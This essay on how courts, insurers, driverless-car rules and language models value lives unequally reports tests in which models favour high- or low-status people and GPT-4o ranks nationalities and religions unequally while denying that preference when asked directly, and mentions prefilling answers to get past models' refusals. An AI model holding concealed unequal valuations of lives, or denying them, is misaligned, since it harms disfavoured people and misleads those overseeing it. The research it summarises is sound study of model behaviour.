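Suppose a company has two identical factories, one in a rich district and one in a poor district. Each factory's fumes will kill one neighbour on average unless the company installs a $3 million filter there. The typical victim's family would lose $200,000 a year for 30 years in the rich district and $25,000 a year in the poor one. A court would also award each family $500,000 for lost companionship.

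| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings, discounted at 1.5% | $4.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Lost companionship | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected damages without a filter | $5.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Cost of a filter | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cheapest choice for the company | Install it | Pay the damages |

A company that minimises its costs protects only the rich district. If it could buy just one filter, it would still choose the rich district even if a filter in the poor district would save four people, because those four deaths would cost it $4.4 million.

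The law of negligence may not correct this. Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. If a court measured the harm by the damages, leaving out the filter in the poor district would not count as careless, and the company would owe the victim's family nothing. Avraham says courts actually require the same care everywhere. The company would then be liable in both districts, but paying $1.1 million would still be cheaper than paying $3 million.

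Unequal access to lawyers can widen the gap. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award. Engstrom and Rabin point out that these lawyers therefore take only cases likely to bring in enough money. If half the families in the poor district could not find a lawyer, the company's expected damages there would fall to about $550,000. Liability insurance doesn't remove the incentive if premiums rise and fall with expected payouts.

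Avraham's own examples are hypothetical and concern race and sex. In one, a school bus company sends its safest buses and best drivers to white boys' schools, which lowers its damages even if just as many children get hurt. In another, a delivery firm drives more slowly in white neighbourhoods and sends more of its trucks through Black ones. Many companies don't know whom they will injure, but landlords know their tenants. In a passage that Weinstein quotes, Chamallas argues that low awards for poor minority children leave landlords with less reason to remove lead paint.

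If a delivery firm's route-planning software counted past injury claims as a cost of each route, it could learn to prefer poor neighbourhoods without any data on race or income, and without anyone at the firm intending it. Banning race tables would weaken this effect but not end it, because claims from poor neighbourhoods would still be smaller.

According to Avraham, conventional law and economics accepts this kind of targeting as efficient because the remaining accidents destroy less economic value. Hylton, in *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, acknowledges that a person who faces discrimination can be victimized twice, first when injured and again when compensated, but doubts that this is a failing of law and economics in general. Avraham replies that targeting saves the company money by shifting harm onto other people, which leaves society worse off.

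Avraham's reply is persuasive where the company only changes who gets hurt, as with the buses. The efficiency argument's deeper fault is that it treats lost earnings as the whole loss from a death. A neighbour who earns $25,000 might still have a value of a statistical life (VSL) of several million dollars. Even someone who accepted valuing lives by income would then have reason to install the second filter.

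### Restoring what was lost

Defenders of lost-earnings damages usually argue that courts exist to put right a particular wrong. If a family has lost $25,000 a year, replacing that amount restores its finances. A larger sum would make the defendant pay for inequality that already existed, which governments can address through taxes and benefits. A uniform award set at the average would also give the families of higher earners, including many who are not rich, less than they lost.

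Avraham answers that damages should restore a person's capacity to earn, and that a Black girl and a white boy should count as having the same capacity. He thinks tables of past wages carry old discrimination into the future. He would replace them with tables of wages, working life and life expectancy that each cover the whole population. He also draws on the economist Louis Kaplow's argument that precise damages are worth the trouble only if they help people take better precautions. More precision about race and sex does the opposite, because it rewards companies for finding out who their victims would be.

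The argument from capacity is strong for children, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to race and sex. A cleaner's daughter has not chosen her expected income any more than a Hispanic boy has. The argument is weaker for a 50-year-old with a long earnings record, whose family depended on an actual wage. In that case the compensation argument seems right, but it does not solve the problem of the two factories.

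### The value of a statistical life in court

In *Valuing Black and Female Lives*, law professor Catherine Sharkey proposes that courts use regulatory agencies' VSL when setting tort damages, the money courts award for wrongful injury or death. Damages based mainly on earnings are far too low to deter fatal accidents, and a uniform VSL would also stop awards for a death from varying by race and sex. At $10 million per death, the company in the example would install both filters.

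Viscusi, who did much to establish the VSL in American regulation, would use it more narrowly. Hersch and Viscusi argued in *Saving Lives through Punitive Damages* (2010) that compensation should continue to follow the family's loss. Where conduct is bad enough for courts to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, they would set the punitive damages so that the total award equals the VSL. With a VSL of $10 million, the company would pay $8.9 million in punitive damages for a death in the poor district and $4.7 million for one in the rich district.

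They would keep the VSL out of ordinary compensation because damages work partly as insurance, which customers pay for through prices. If a product kills one buyer in 100,000 and the company pays $1.2 million for each death, damages add $12 to the price. At $10 million per death, they add $100, unless the maker can remove the danger cheaply. A buyer with no dependants gets little from the extra $88, which mostly buys a larger payment to the heirs.

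That objection is weaker for the factory's neighbours, who buy nothing from it. Hersch and Viscusi's proposal also wouldn't cover most accidents, because they involve ordinary carelessness and don't qualify for punitive damages. A company that was merely careless would still owe $1.1 million in one district and $5.3 million in the other.

A court could close the gap by separating what the company pays from what the family receives. The company would pay $10 million for either death, the family would receive enough to cover its actual loss, and the rest would go to a public fund. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages. Victims' lawyers would probably resist extending this to other damages, and families might have less reason to sue if most of the money went to the fund.

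A company can also apply the VSL to its own safety decisions before any court requires it. Its software could use one value for every neighbour's life when choosing where to put filters, while its accountants set money aside for the damages courts award. But the company would spend $3 million in the poor district to avoid $1.1 million in damages, and a competitor that considered only damages would have lower costs.

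## What insurers price

A company that carelessly kills someone usually has liability insurance to pay the damages, so court awards affect its safety budget through its premiums. Life insurance, by contrast, pays a family when one of its members dies. Payouts from both tend to rise with the dead person's income, but neither measures what that person would have paid to stay alive.

### How much life insurance a person can buy

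Life insurers limit how much cover a person can buy, based mainly on income. MassMutual's *Financial Guidelines* allow up to 40 times yearly earnings for applicants aged 18 to 40, 25 times for those aged 51 to 60 and 5 times from age 76. Lincoln Financial, another American insurer, starts at 35 times and drops to 5 times at 66. On MassMutual's scale, a 30-year-old cleaner who earns $25,000 could buy $1 million of cover, and a surgeon of the same age who earns $400,000 could buy $16 million.

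In financial underwriting, insurers check that a payout would not far exceed the family's financial loss. Such a payout would leave the family richer after the death, which creates a motive for fraud or even murder. Assurity therefore aims for a sum that maintains the family's previous lifestyle, which it calls the "Human Life Value".

The rules for people without a salary show that the name is misleading. MassMutual lets a non-working spouse have as much cover as the working spouse, up to $10 million. Equitable Life of Canada's *Financial Underwriting Guidelines* (2022) allow unemployed applicants up to $250,000. Lincoln limits a child's cover in most states to half of a parent's. A person's limit can therefore jump when they marry, even though their desire to live hasn't changed.

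### Insuring what money can't replace

Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, explain why the amount of insurance people buy is a poor measure of the value of their safety. They call a good irreplaceable if no market sells an equivalent, as with good health or the life of a child. Someone who can insure a replaceable good at a fair price will insure it fully, and then won't mind whether they lose it. With an irreplaceable good, they buy insurance only until an extra dollar would be worth as much to them after the loss as before it, and they would still much rather not suffer the loss.

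In the notation used earlier for the VSL, and with lost earnings added, their result becomes

VSL = I + [u(w₁) − v(w₂)] ÷ u′(w₁)

Here, I is the insurance cover the person buys at a fair price, w₁ is their wealth if they live, and w₂ is what their heirs have if they die, including the payout. The first term reflects the lower premium a safer person pays. The second is the dollar value of being alive, which an analysis of insurance alone leaves out.

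Suppose a parent has $1.5 million, including $1 million in future earnings. They would give up 90% of their wealth to escape certain death, and they value a dollar equally whether they spend it or leave it to their children. If u(w) is the logarithm of 10w and v(w) is the logarithm of w, the parent buys $1 million of life insurance, exactly replacing the lost earnings, and has a VSL of about $4.5 million. A retired parent with the same preferences and $1.5 million in savings buys no life insurance but still has a VSL of about $3.5 million.

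Children are the extreme case. Cook and Graham note that a household that insured only its financial losses would want a negative amount of insurance on a dependent child, because the child costs it money. This does not mean that the parents place a negative value on the child's safety.

Their analysis also implies a limit on how far courts should raise low awards. The sum that would fully make up for an irreplaceable loss is larger than the value people put on avoiding small risks of it. The retired parent would need to leave the heirs another $13.5 million to make up for dying, which is almost four times the VSL. If companies had to pay that much for every death, they would spend more on safety than people want. Awards based on lost earnings lead companies to spend too little.

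### A premium that follows the payout

A liability insurer has no need to value anyone's life. It estimates what it will have to pay out, then adds something for expenses and profit:

premium = expected deaths × average payout per death × (1 + loading)

Suppose a company sells software that recommends drug doses to two chains of clinics, one in rich districts and one in poor districts. The software's errors kill an average of two patients a year in each chain. The patients resemble the two factories' neighbours in the earlier example, so a death costs $5.3 million in damages in the rich districts and $1.1 million in the poor ones. Every family sues and wins, and the insurer's loading is 30%.

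| | Rich districts | Poor districts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 2 |
| Expected payouts | $10.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Yearly premium | $13.8 million | $2.9 million |
| Premium saved by preventing one death a year | $6.9 million | $1.4 million |

If a second check on each dose costs $3 million a year per chain and would prevent one of the two deaths, the company will pay for it only in the rich districts. The software is equally dangerous in both places, but endangering a poor patient costs the company about a fifth as much. Past claims are enough to cause this without any data on income, as with the delivery firm's route planner.

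An insurer that couldn't tell the two chains apart would protect the poor patients better. It would charge both chains for the average payout of $3.2 million, or about $4.2 million per expected death after loading. At that rate, the check would be worth buying in both chains. But competition works against this pooling, because a rival with better data could offer a low rate to companies that serve only poor districts, and the first insurer would then have to raise its rate for its remaining customers.

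### Actuarial fairness

Insurers defend this kind of sorting as actuarially fair, meaning that each customer pays the expected cost of their own risk, plus a loading for expenses and profit. Under this principle, careful drivers don't subsidise reckless ones, and anyone who reduces their risk saves money. Sorting also helps insurers keep low-risk customers, who leave a company that overcharges them.

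The main objection is that an accurate price can still be unjust, because people don't choose many of the things that predict their claims. Someone who can only afford a flat beside a dangerous junction may pay more for car insurance than someone on a quiet suburban street. The higher premium then adds to the disadvantage that led them to live by the junction.

Prices in poorer areas can also exceed what the risk explains. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with payouts in four American states and found some large insurers charged up to 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. In one example, a driver in East Garfield Park, a poor part of Chicago, paid more than three times as much as a driver with a similar policy in wealthier Lake View. Insurers disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, stricter actuarial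 fairness would have lowered some of those premiums, but it would not help the person beside the junction.

Liability insurance adds a further unfairness. A resident of a dangerous area pays more for their own cover, while a haulage firm pays less to drive through it because the people it might kill earn little. Both premiums can accurately reflect expected claims. But the firm's low premium leaves residents with part of the cost of the risk it brings, so the usual defence of actuarial fairness, that people should bear the cost of the risks they bring, fails here too.

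### Insurance for harm by AI systems

Insurers are now selling cover for AI while excluding it from their ordinary policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products and policy extensions that cover AI and six sets of actual or expected exclusions. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against a model's performance getting worse as conditions change. Armilla launched AI liability cover, backed by the Lloyd's market, in April 2025. The list relies on public materials, including marketing, so it shows what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay on a claim.

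The amounts insurers cover are small. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, $50 million corresponds to five deaths.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms from general liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model that can create content or responses.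 A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice would probably fall under that definition.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A filing lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't require it to. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and described claims so far as very limited (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper on frontier AI, reports that brokers generally expect policies that don't mention AI to pay for most of the kinds of AI harm that have occurred so far. The paper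 treats catastrophes as a separate problem.

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million in 2025, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, 2025).

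Insurers hesitate partly because they have little reliable data on AI incidents, as EconoFact notes. They also can't easily see how a customer uses a model or whether its safeguards are in place. Many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurance depends on most customers not having a loss in the same year. Today's premiums are therefore a poor guide even to the size of the risk.

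### Safety standards set by insurers

Some researchers want insurers to set safety standards for AI, as they have for other technologies. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building law. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards, so that insurers could charge less to cover safer systems. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a similar case from the history of fire insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, but two of them founded an AI insurer and the third advises it.

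*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that if insurers and their customers all adopt one such standard, judges and juries may start to treat it as what a reasonable company does. That would make lawsuits more predictable and risks easier to insure. The paper also warns that a premature standard could become law and turn into a box-ticking exercise.

A common standard could remove the difference between rich and poor patients by applying the same rules in every clinic, but it would still reflect what insurers pay. In the example, preventing an average death saves about $4.2 million in premiums, so a standard designed to save customers money would include the $3 million check. It would leave out a check that cost $6 million per expected death averted, even though that check passes easily at a VSL of $10 million. Every life would be valued equally, but at less than half the figure regulators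 use. CSIS acknowledges a broader concern that insurers answer to no voters and don't have to weigh any public interest beyond their own losses.

Insurance also depends on someone being liable. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposals for the state, argues that insurance without liability will probably not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report risks and safeguards and doesn't focus on liability for harm.

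Making developers liable for all harm, whether or not they were careless, also has a drawback. LexBlog reprints the abstract of a paper in which the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld observes that many victims already have health insurance. These customers would pay twice for the same cover, through their own premiums and through the price of the product. They would lose overall unless the extra safety was worth more than the second payment. This argument is weaker for people without their own insurance.

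### Caps, exclusions and bankruptcy

A developer that let premiums guide its safety spending would value each life at the expected court award plus the insurer's loading. That is $6.9 million for a patient in the rich districts and $1.4 million for one in the poor districts, with lower values wherever families seldom sue. The values fall further once losses exceed what the insurer or the company can pay.

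If an insurance policy excludes deaths caused by AI, those deaths no longer affect the premium. A large developer would still have to pay the damages itself, so it might take more care than if it were insured. A start-up with $2 million can lose no more than that, however many people it kills, and the victims' families may get almost nothing.

A disaster could put even a large developer in the start-up's position. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company that made it. If the company and its insurers can pay $10 billion between them, they pay $10,000 per death. A precaution that cut the toll to 100,000 would save the company nothing, because damages of $1.1 million per death would still total $110 billion, far more than they could pay. An additional death would therefore add nothing to the company's costs, whether the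 victim was rich or poor.

Noema suggests punitive damages as a remedy. These would have an effect on disasters of this size only if courts awarded them for smaller accidents, when the company could still pay, and based the amount on how much worse the accident could have been, which nobody can estimate well.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes capping the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. With a cap of $1 billion, the developer would stop paying after about 190 deaths in the rich districts or 910 in the poor ones. Protection against a larger disaster would have to come from the conditions for the certificate. Whoever wrote those conditions could limit each person's risk directly, as nuclear regulators do, without assigning a dollar value to anyone's life.

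## Self-driving cars and social status

German law forbids a driverless car to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one person or another. In the largest survey of such dilemmas, people did weigh lives that way, sparing executives more often than homeless people. Language models have favoured high-status people in some tests and low-status people in others. But crashes that force such a choice are rare. Far more often, a car's software has to set how much delay to accept to slightly reduce someone's risk, and a company could make that depend on the person's income without clearly breaking the German rule.

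### The German rule

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission in 2016, chaired by a former constitutional judge, with members from law, philosophy, the church and the car industry. Its report for the ministry (BMVI), *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" and names age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It doesn't mention income or status, although the word "any" suggests that the listed features are only examples.

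The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, put a similar clause into law in July 2021. The clause is in section 1e of the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). A car that drives itself within an approved area must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of their importance and puts human life first.
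3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The third requirement does not list specific characteristics, so on an ordinary reading it covers income and status as well as age and sex. The manufacturer has to declare that the car meets all three requirements before the federal motor authority will approve it.

Rule 9 also forbids carmakers to offset victims against one another, such as by sacrificing one person to save several. Under the same rule, though, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciles the two by asking what people would want before anyone knew who would be hit. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of those it later harms, much as compulsory vaccination is in the interest of the few it injures. The commission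 could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them. The statute's three requirements don't mention numbers of victims.

German permits are valid only in Germany. In its explanation of the bill, the government promised to adapt the law if necessary once the European Union had its own rules. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) contains nearly the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Two earlier European documents on the ethics of driverless cars only make recommendations: the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) and the Czech Ministry of Transport's *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021).

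### What the Moral Machine measured

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when it must kill one of two groups. Each visitor sees 13 dilemmas, which vary nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether people are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, 2024). In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results, which cover roughly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

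For each factor, researchers calculate how much it changes a group's chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives the human figure for higher status as 0.3. People choosing between a high-status and a low-status person therefore spare the high-status person about 65% of the time. The preference for young people over old people is stronger, at 0.5.

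Awad and colleagues found a stronger preference for sparing high-status people in countries with more economic inequality. They suggested that living with inequality may shape people's moral views, or that egalitarian norms may influence both inequality and those views. A carmaker that programmed its cars to follow each country's preferences would protect poor pedestrians least in the most unequal countries.

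Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know what the public thinks, but did not argue that public preferences should settle the rules. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) likewise stresses that the data describe how people answer, not how a system should act. The participants were volunteers, and most of the data reflect Western preferences, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) points out.

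"Status" in these dilemmas is also a poor proxy for income. Jin and colleagues count executives and doctors as high status, and criminals and homeless people as low. People may spare a doctor for the sake of the doctor's future patients, or sacrifice a criminal because they think criminals deserve less protection, rather than because of either person's income.

Even if the preference were purely about income, copying it would not reduce deaths. Suppose cars face 1,000 dilemmas a year, each between one rich and one poor pedestrian. About 500 of each die if the cars choose at random, and 350 rich and 650 poor pedestrians die if the cars follow the survey, so the total is 1,000 either way. A rule that saves the larger group can pass the commission's test because it can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hit. A status rule fails because it raises the risk to poor people, who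 know in advance that they are poor.

Other critics find such dilemmas too narrow or unrealistic. In the survey's scenarios, the car can identify the people in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. The commission observed in 2017 that no system could yet predict the outcome of a crash that reliably. A car's cameras also cannot determine a stranger's income.

### The same dilemmas for language models

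Researchers have tested language models on these dilemmas by making them choose between two outcomes, over many pairs. Ahmad and Takemoto report that carmakers are exploring language models for driving, but Jin and colleagues consider current models unsuitable for real moral decisions. The results are more useful as evidence of the preferences models acquire in training.

Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in 107 languages. Many models refuse to choose between human lives, so the prompt included the start of an answer, saying that the car "should save", for the model to finish. All seven of the Meta Llama models in the study favoured people of higher status. Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, usually on 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each, and found preferences in both directions. The table gives some results from both studies as percentages, with Ahmad and Takemoto's figures converted from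 a scale of −1 to 1.

| Who chose | How often they spared the higher-status side |
|---|---|
| People (Moral Machine) | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% |

Most of Google's other Gemma models were neutral or favoured lower status. The three Claude models favoured low-status people about as strongly as humans favour high-status people. Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that some models exaggerate a principle of protecting the vulnerable. This bias may be kinder, but it would still break the German rule.

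The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. Vida and colleagues tried 12 models in ten languages and dropped five that refused or ignored the instructions. Three of the remaining seven chose more or less at random. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant preference on status. Llama 3 70B preferred to spare people of lower status over higher, pets over humans, and smaller groups over larger ones. All three preferences were the reverse of those it showed in Jin and colleagues' test, where it spared the higher-status side 71% of the time.

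One possible explanation is the wording of the questions. Vida and colleagues asked the model to choose a scenario, while Jin and colleagues asked whom the car should save. When asked to choose a scenario, Llama may have named the group to save instead. If so, its apparent preference for saving low-status people came from misreading the question, and a car whose software made the same mistake would run over the people it had selected to save.

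A model's preference can also change with the persona it is given. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model to answer as particular kinds of people. GPT-4o favoured people of higher status when it had no persona or answered as a conservative, but favoured people of lower status when it answered as a progressive. No human demographic group in the comparison reversed its preference. Telling GPT-4o that it earned over $80,000 or under $10,000 a year made much less difference than giving it a political identity. A carmaker that let a model adopt the car owner's outlook could therefore unintentionally change whom the car protects.

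### Newer and larger models

Newer versions of a language model do not consistently give answers closer to those of humans. Ahmad and Takemoto found that Claude Sonnet's answers moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku's moved further away. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which works through a problem before answering, behaved much like GPT-4o.

Takemoto's later study, from January 2026, covers 75 model configurations, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. It measures the overall distance between each model's nine preferences and people's. A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people on average. Reasoning models are also closer, especially among small models. Release date makes no clear difference after accounting for size and reasoning, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend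 to appear.

The distance combines all nine factors, so a model can come closer to people without changing its preference on status. It is also a poor measure of whether a model should be trusted with a car. Take a model that agrees with people on everything else but ignores age, sex, fitness and status, as German law requires. The human preferences on these four factors are about 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so its distance from people is

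√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62

The closest model in Ahmad and Takemoto's study, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, had a distance of about 0.6. The law-abiding model would rank no better, and training it to reduce its distance further would mean training it to break the law.

### How a planner weighs risk in ordinary driving

A car in ordinary traffic chooses a speed and a path many times a second, and each choice exposes the people nearby to a small chance of injury. The car's planning software scores each possible path and chooses the one with the lowest score. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner, for example, adds a weighted collision risk to a measure of lost travel efficiency.

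Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues proposed a more detailed cost function for risk in 2021. They define a road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The function then adds three terms, each with a weight that the designer sets:

- the total risk to everyone involved
- the differences between people's risks
- the worst harm that the path could do to anyone.

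The second term stops the planner from putting all the danger on one person. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 3 in 100 million and the car's passenger none, while another gives each of them 2 in 100 million. The first path has the lower total risk, 3 against 4. But if the first two terms have equal weights and the third is the same for both paths, the first path scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the second 4 + 0 = 4. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is the second, whoever the cyclist is.

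A value for a life enters when the planner also counts time. In its simplest form, the cost is

cost = c × delay + V × (sum of everyone's risk of death)

where c is the value of a second and V is the value of preventing one expected death.

For example, suppose that slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour beside a row of parked cars delays the passenger by five seconds and reduces the chance of killing a pedestrian who steps out by 1.6 in 100 million. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, five seconds are worth 2.8 cents. The car should slow down if V × 1.6/100,000,000 is more than 2.8 cents, which means V is above about $1.7 million.

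### A planner that minimises liability

A company could replace V with the damages it expects to pay for a death. These follow lost earnings, so they vary with the street. In the earlier example of the two factories, a death cost $5.3 million in the rich district and $1.1 million in the poor one. If the company is always liable, the same row of parked cars gives these results:

| What the planner counts for a death | Value of the lower risk | Value of five seconds | Does the car slow down? |
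|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $10 million, everywhere | 16 cents | 2.8 cents | Yes |
| Expected damages, rich district | 8.5 cents | 2.8 cents | Yes |
| Expected damages, poor district | 1.8 cents | 2.8 cents | No |

The car drives faster through the poor district. A map of past payouts is enough to cause this, as with the delivery firm's route planner. The extra speed would kill one more person per 62.5 million drives on average.

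A planner that minimised liability would also give less weight to a death when the company could blame the victim. It could even choose the deadlier of two crashes, because damages for a survivor include lifelong medical care, and a company might owe more to a paralysed pedestrian than to the family of one who died.

The German clause may not prevent any of this in ordinary driving. Its ban on weighting applies when a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, not when it could safely slow down. A company could also argue that its map ranks streets, and that a street is not a personal characteristic. The statute's more general requirement to avoid and reduce harm might still apply, and the commission's fifth rule calls for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but neither specifies how much delay a car must accept. A regulator could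 address this by requiring cars to give a pedestrian's risk the same weight on every street.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, identifies a different problem, which would remain even if everyone had the same income. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each passenger loses $25,000, so the accident costs $50,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the passenger in the other car, it recovers the $25,000 through the fees it charges its own customers. Each traveller then pays $25,000 in fees per accident and receives full compensation for their own loss. Without liability, each would bear their own $25,000 loss. Either way, travellers face only half the cost of the accident, so they demand too little safety and travel too much.

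Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state. Each traveller would then pay $25,000 through fees and bear their own loss, for the full total of $50,000. Shavell bases the payment on the harm done, but a government could set it at one VSL for every death, similar to the earlier idea of separating what a company pays from what a family receives. It could charge the same amount for pedestrian deaths, which Shavell's model of two-car collisions leaves out. At $10 million per death, even a planner that minimised the company's payments would slow down in both districts. Bereaved families would then need compensation from another source, for example a public fund or their own insurance.

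## How language models trade lives between nationalities

Language models differ in whether they spare high-status or low-status people in driving dilemmas. Researchers can estimate exchange rates between the lives of different nationalities with a similar test that varies the number of people on each side. In the best-known result, from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It generally ranked people from poor countries above people from rich ones. Economists get the opposite ranking when they scale the value of a statistical life (VSL) to national income.

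Later tests also find that models rank groups of people, but the size of the gaps changes with the wording of the question and the surrounding task. The size matters for a system that makes safety tradeoffs, because a ranking alone doesn't show how many lives the model would give up or how much money it would spend.

### From choices to an exchange rate

*Utility Engineering* starts by having a model choose between two outcomes, such as people from one country or another recovering from a terminal illness. The researchers ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only the answer A or B. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.

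They then give every outcome a utility with a mean μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the utilities predict the model's choices as well as possible:

P(model picks x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. For each group of people, the researchers fit a curve through the mean utilities of saving different numbers N:

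U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The slope a measures how strongly the model responds to numbers. Since ln(1) is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups' curves have the same height. For groups A and B, that is

N_B = exp( [a_A·ln(N_A) + b_A − b_B] ÷ a_B )

Invented numbers can illustrate the famous result that one Japanese life is valued the same as about 10 American lives. If the utility of N lives is 0.5·ln(N) + b, with b at 0 for Japan and −1.15 for the United States, then one Japanese life has a utility of 0. N American lives have the same utility when 0.5·ln(N) − 1.15 = 0, so ln(N) is 2.3 and N is about 10.

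A rate of ten doesn't require an overwhelming preference. If σ is 1 for both outcomes, a model with these curves picks one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time. The rate is high partly because the slope is shallow. With a slope of 1, the same gap in utility would give a rate of about 3, and with a slope of 0.25 it would give about 100. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives. Answers to many VSL surveys are similarly insensitive to the size of the risk.

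Under the logarithmic curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 10 instead of one. A regulator with a uniform VSL would give the 90 extra people in the first case ten times as much weight as the nine extra people in the second case.

If two groups' slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake, which a single published rate does not show. If the American slope in the example is raised to 0.6, one Japanese life equals 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal only about 315 American lives, or 3.2 per Japanese life.

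The choices fit the model of utilities well. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92% of the choices the researchers held back from the fitting, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. Its utilities for various outcomes also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after long software logs.

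### Poor countries above rich ones

GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. This roughly reverses the order of national income. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer who later extended the test, puts the exchange rate at roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life.

By contrast, benefit transfer with an income elasticity of 1 counts an American life for about 40 times as much as a Kenyan one. Distributional weights would produce GPT-4o's ratio only if they favoured the poor very strongly. If Americans earn 20 times as much as Nigerians and the VSL rises in proportion to income, a Nigerian life counts for 20 times as much as an American one only when η, the rate at which a dollar loses value as income rises, is 2. That is well above the 1.4 that the White House briefly used.

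Nothing suggests that GPT-4o's ranking comes from such reasoning about income. The model also treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life, and placed Muslims above both. *Utility Engineering* reports that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. A planner that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would let nine American patients die to save one Japanese patient.

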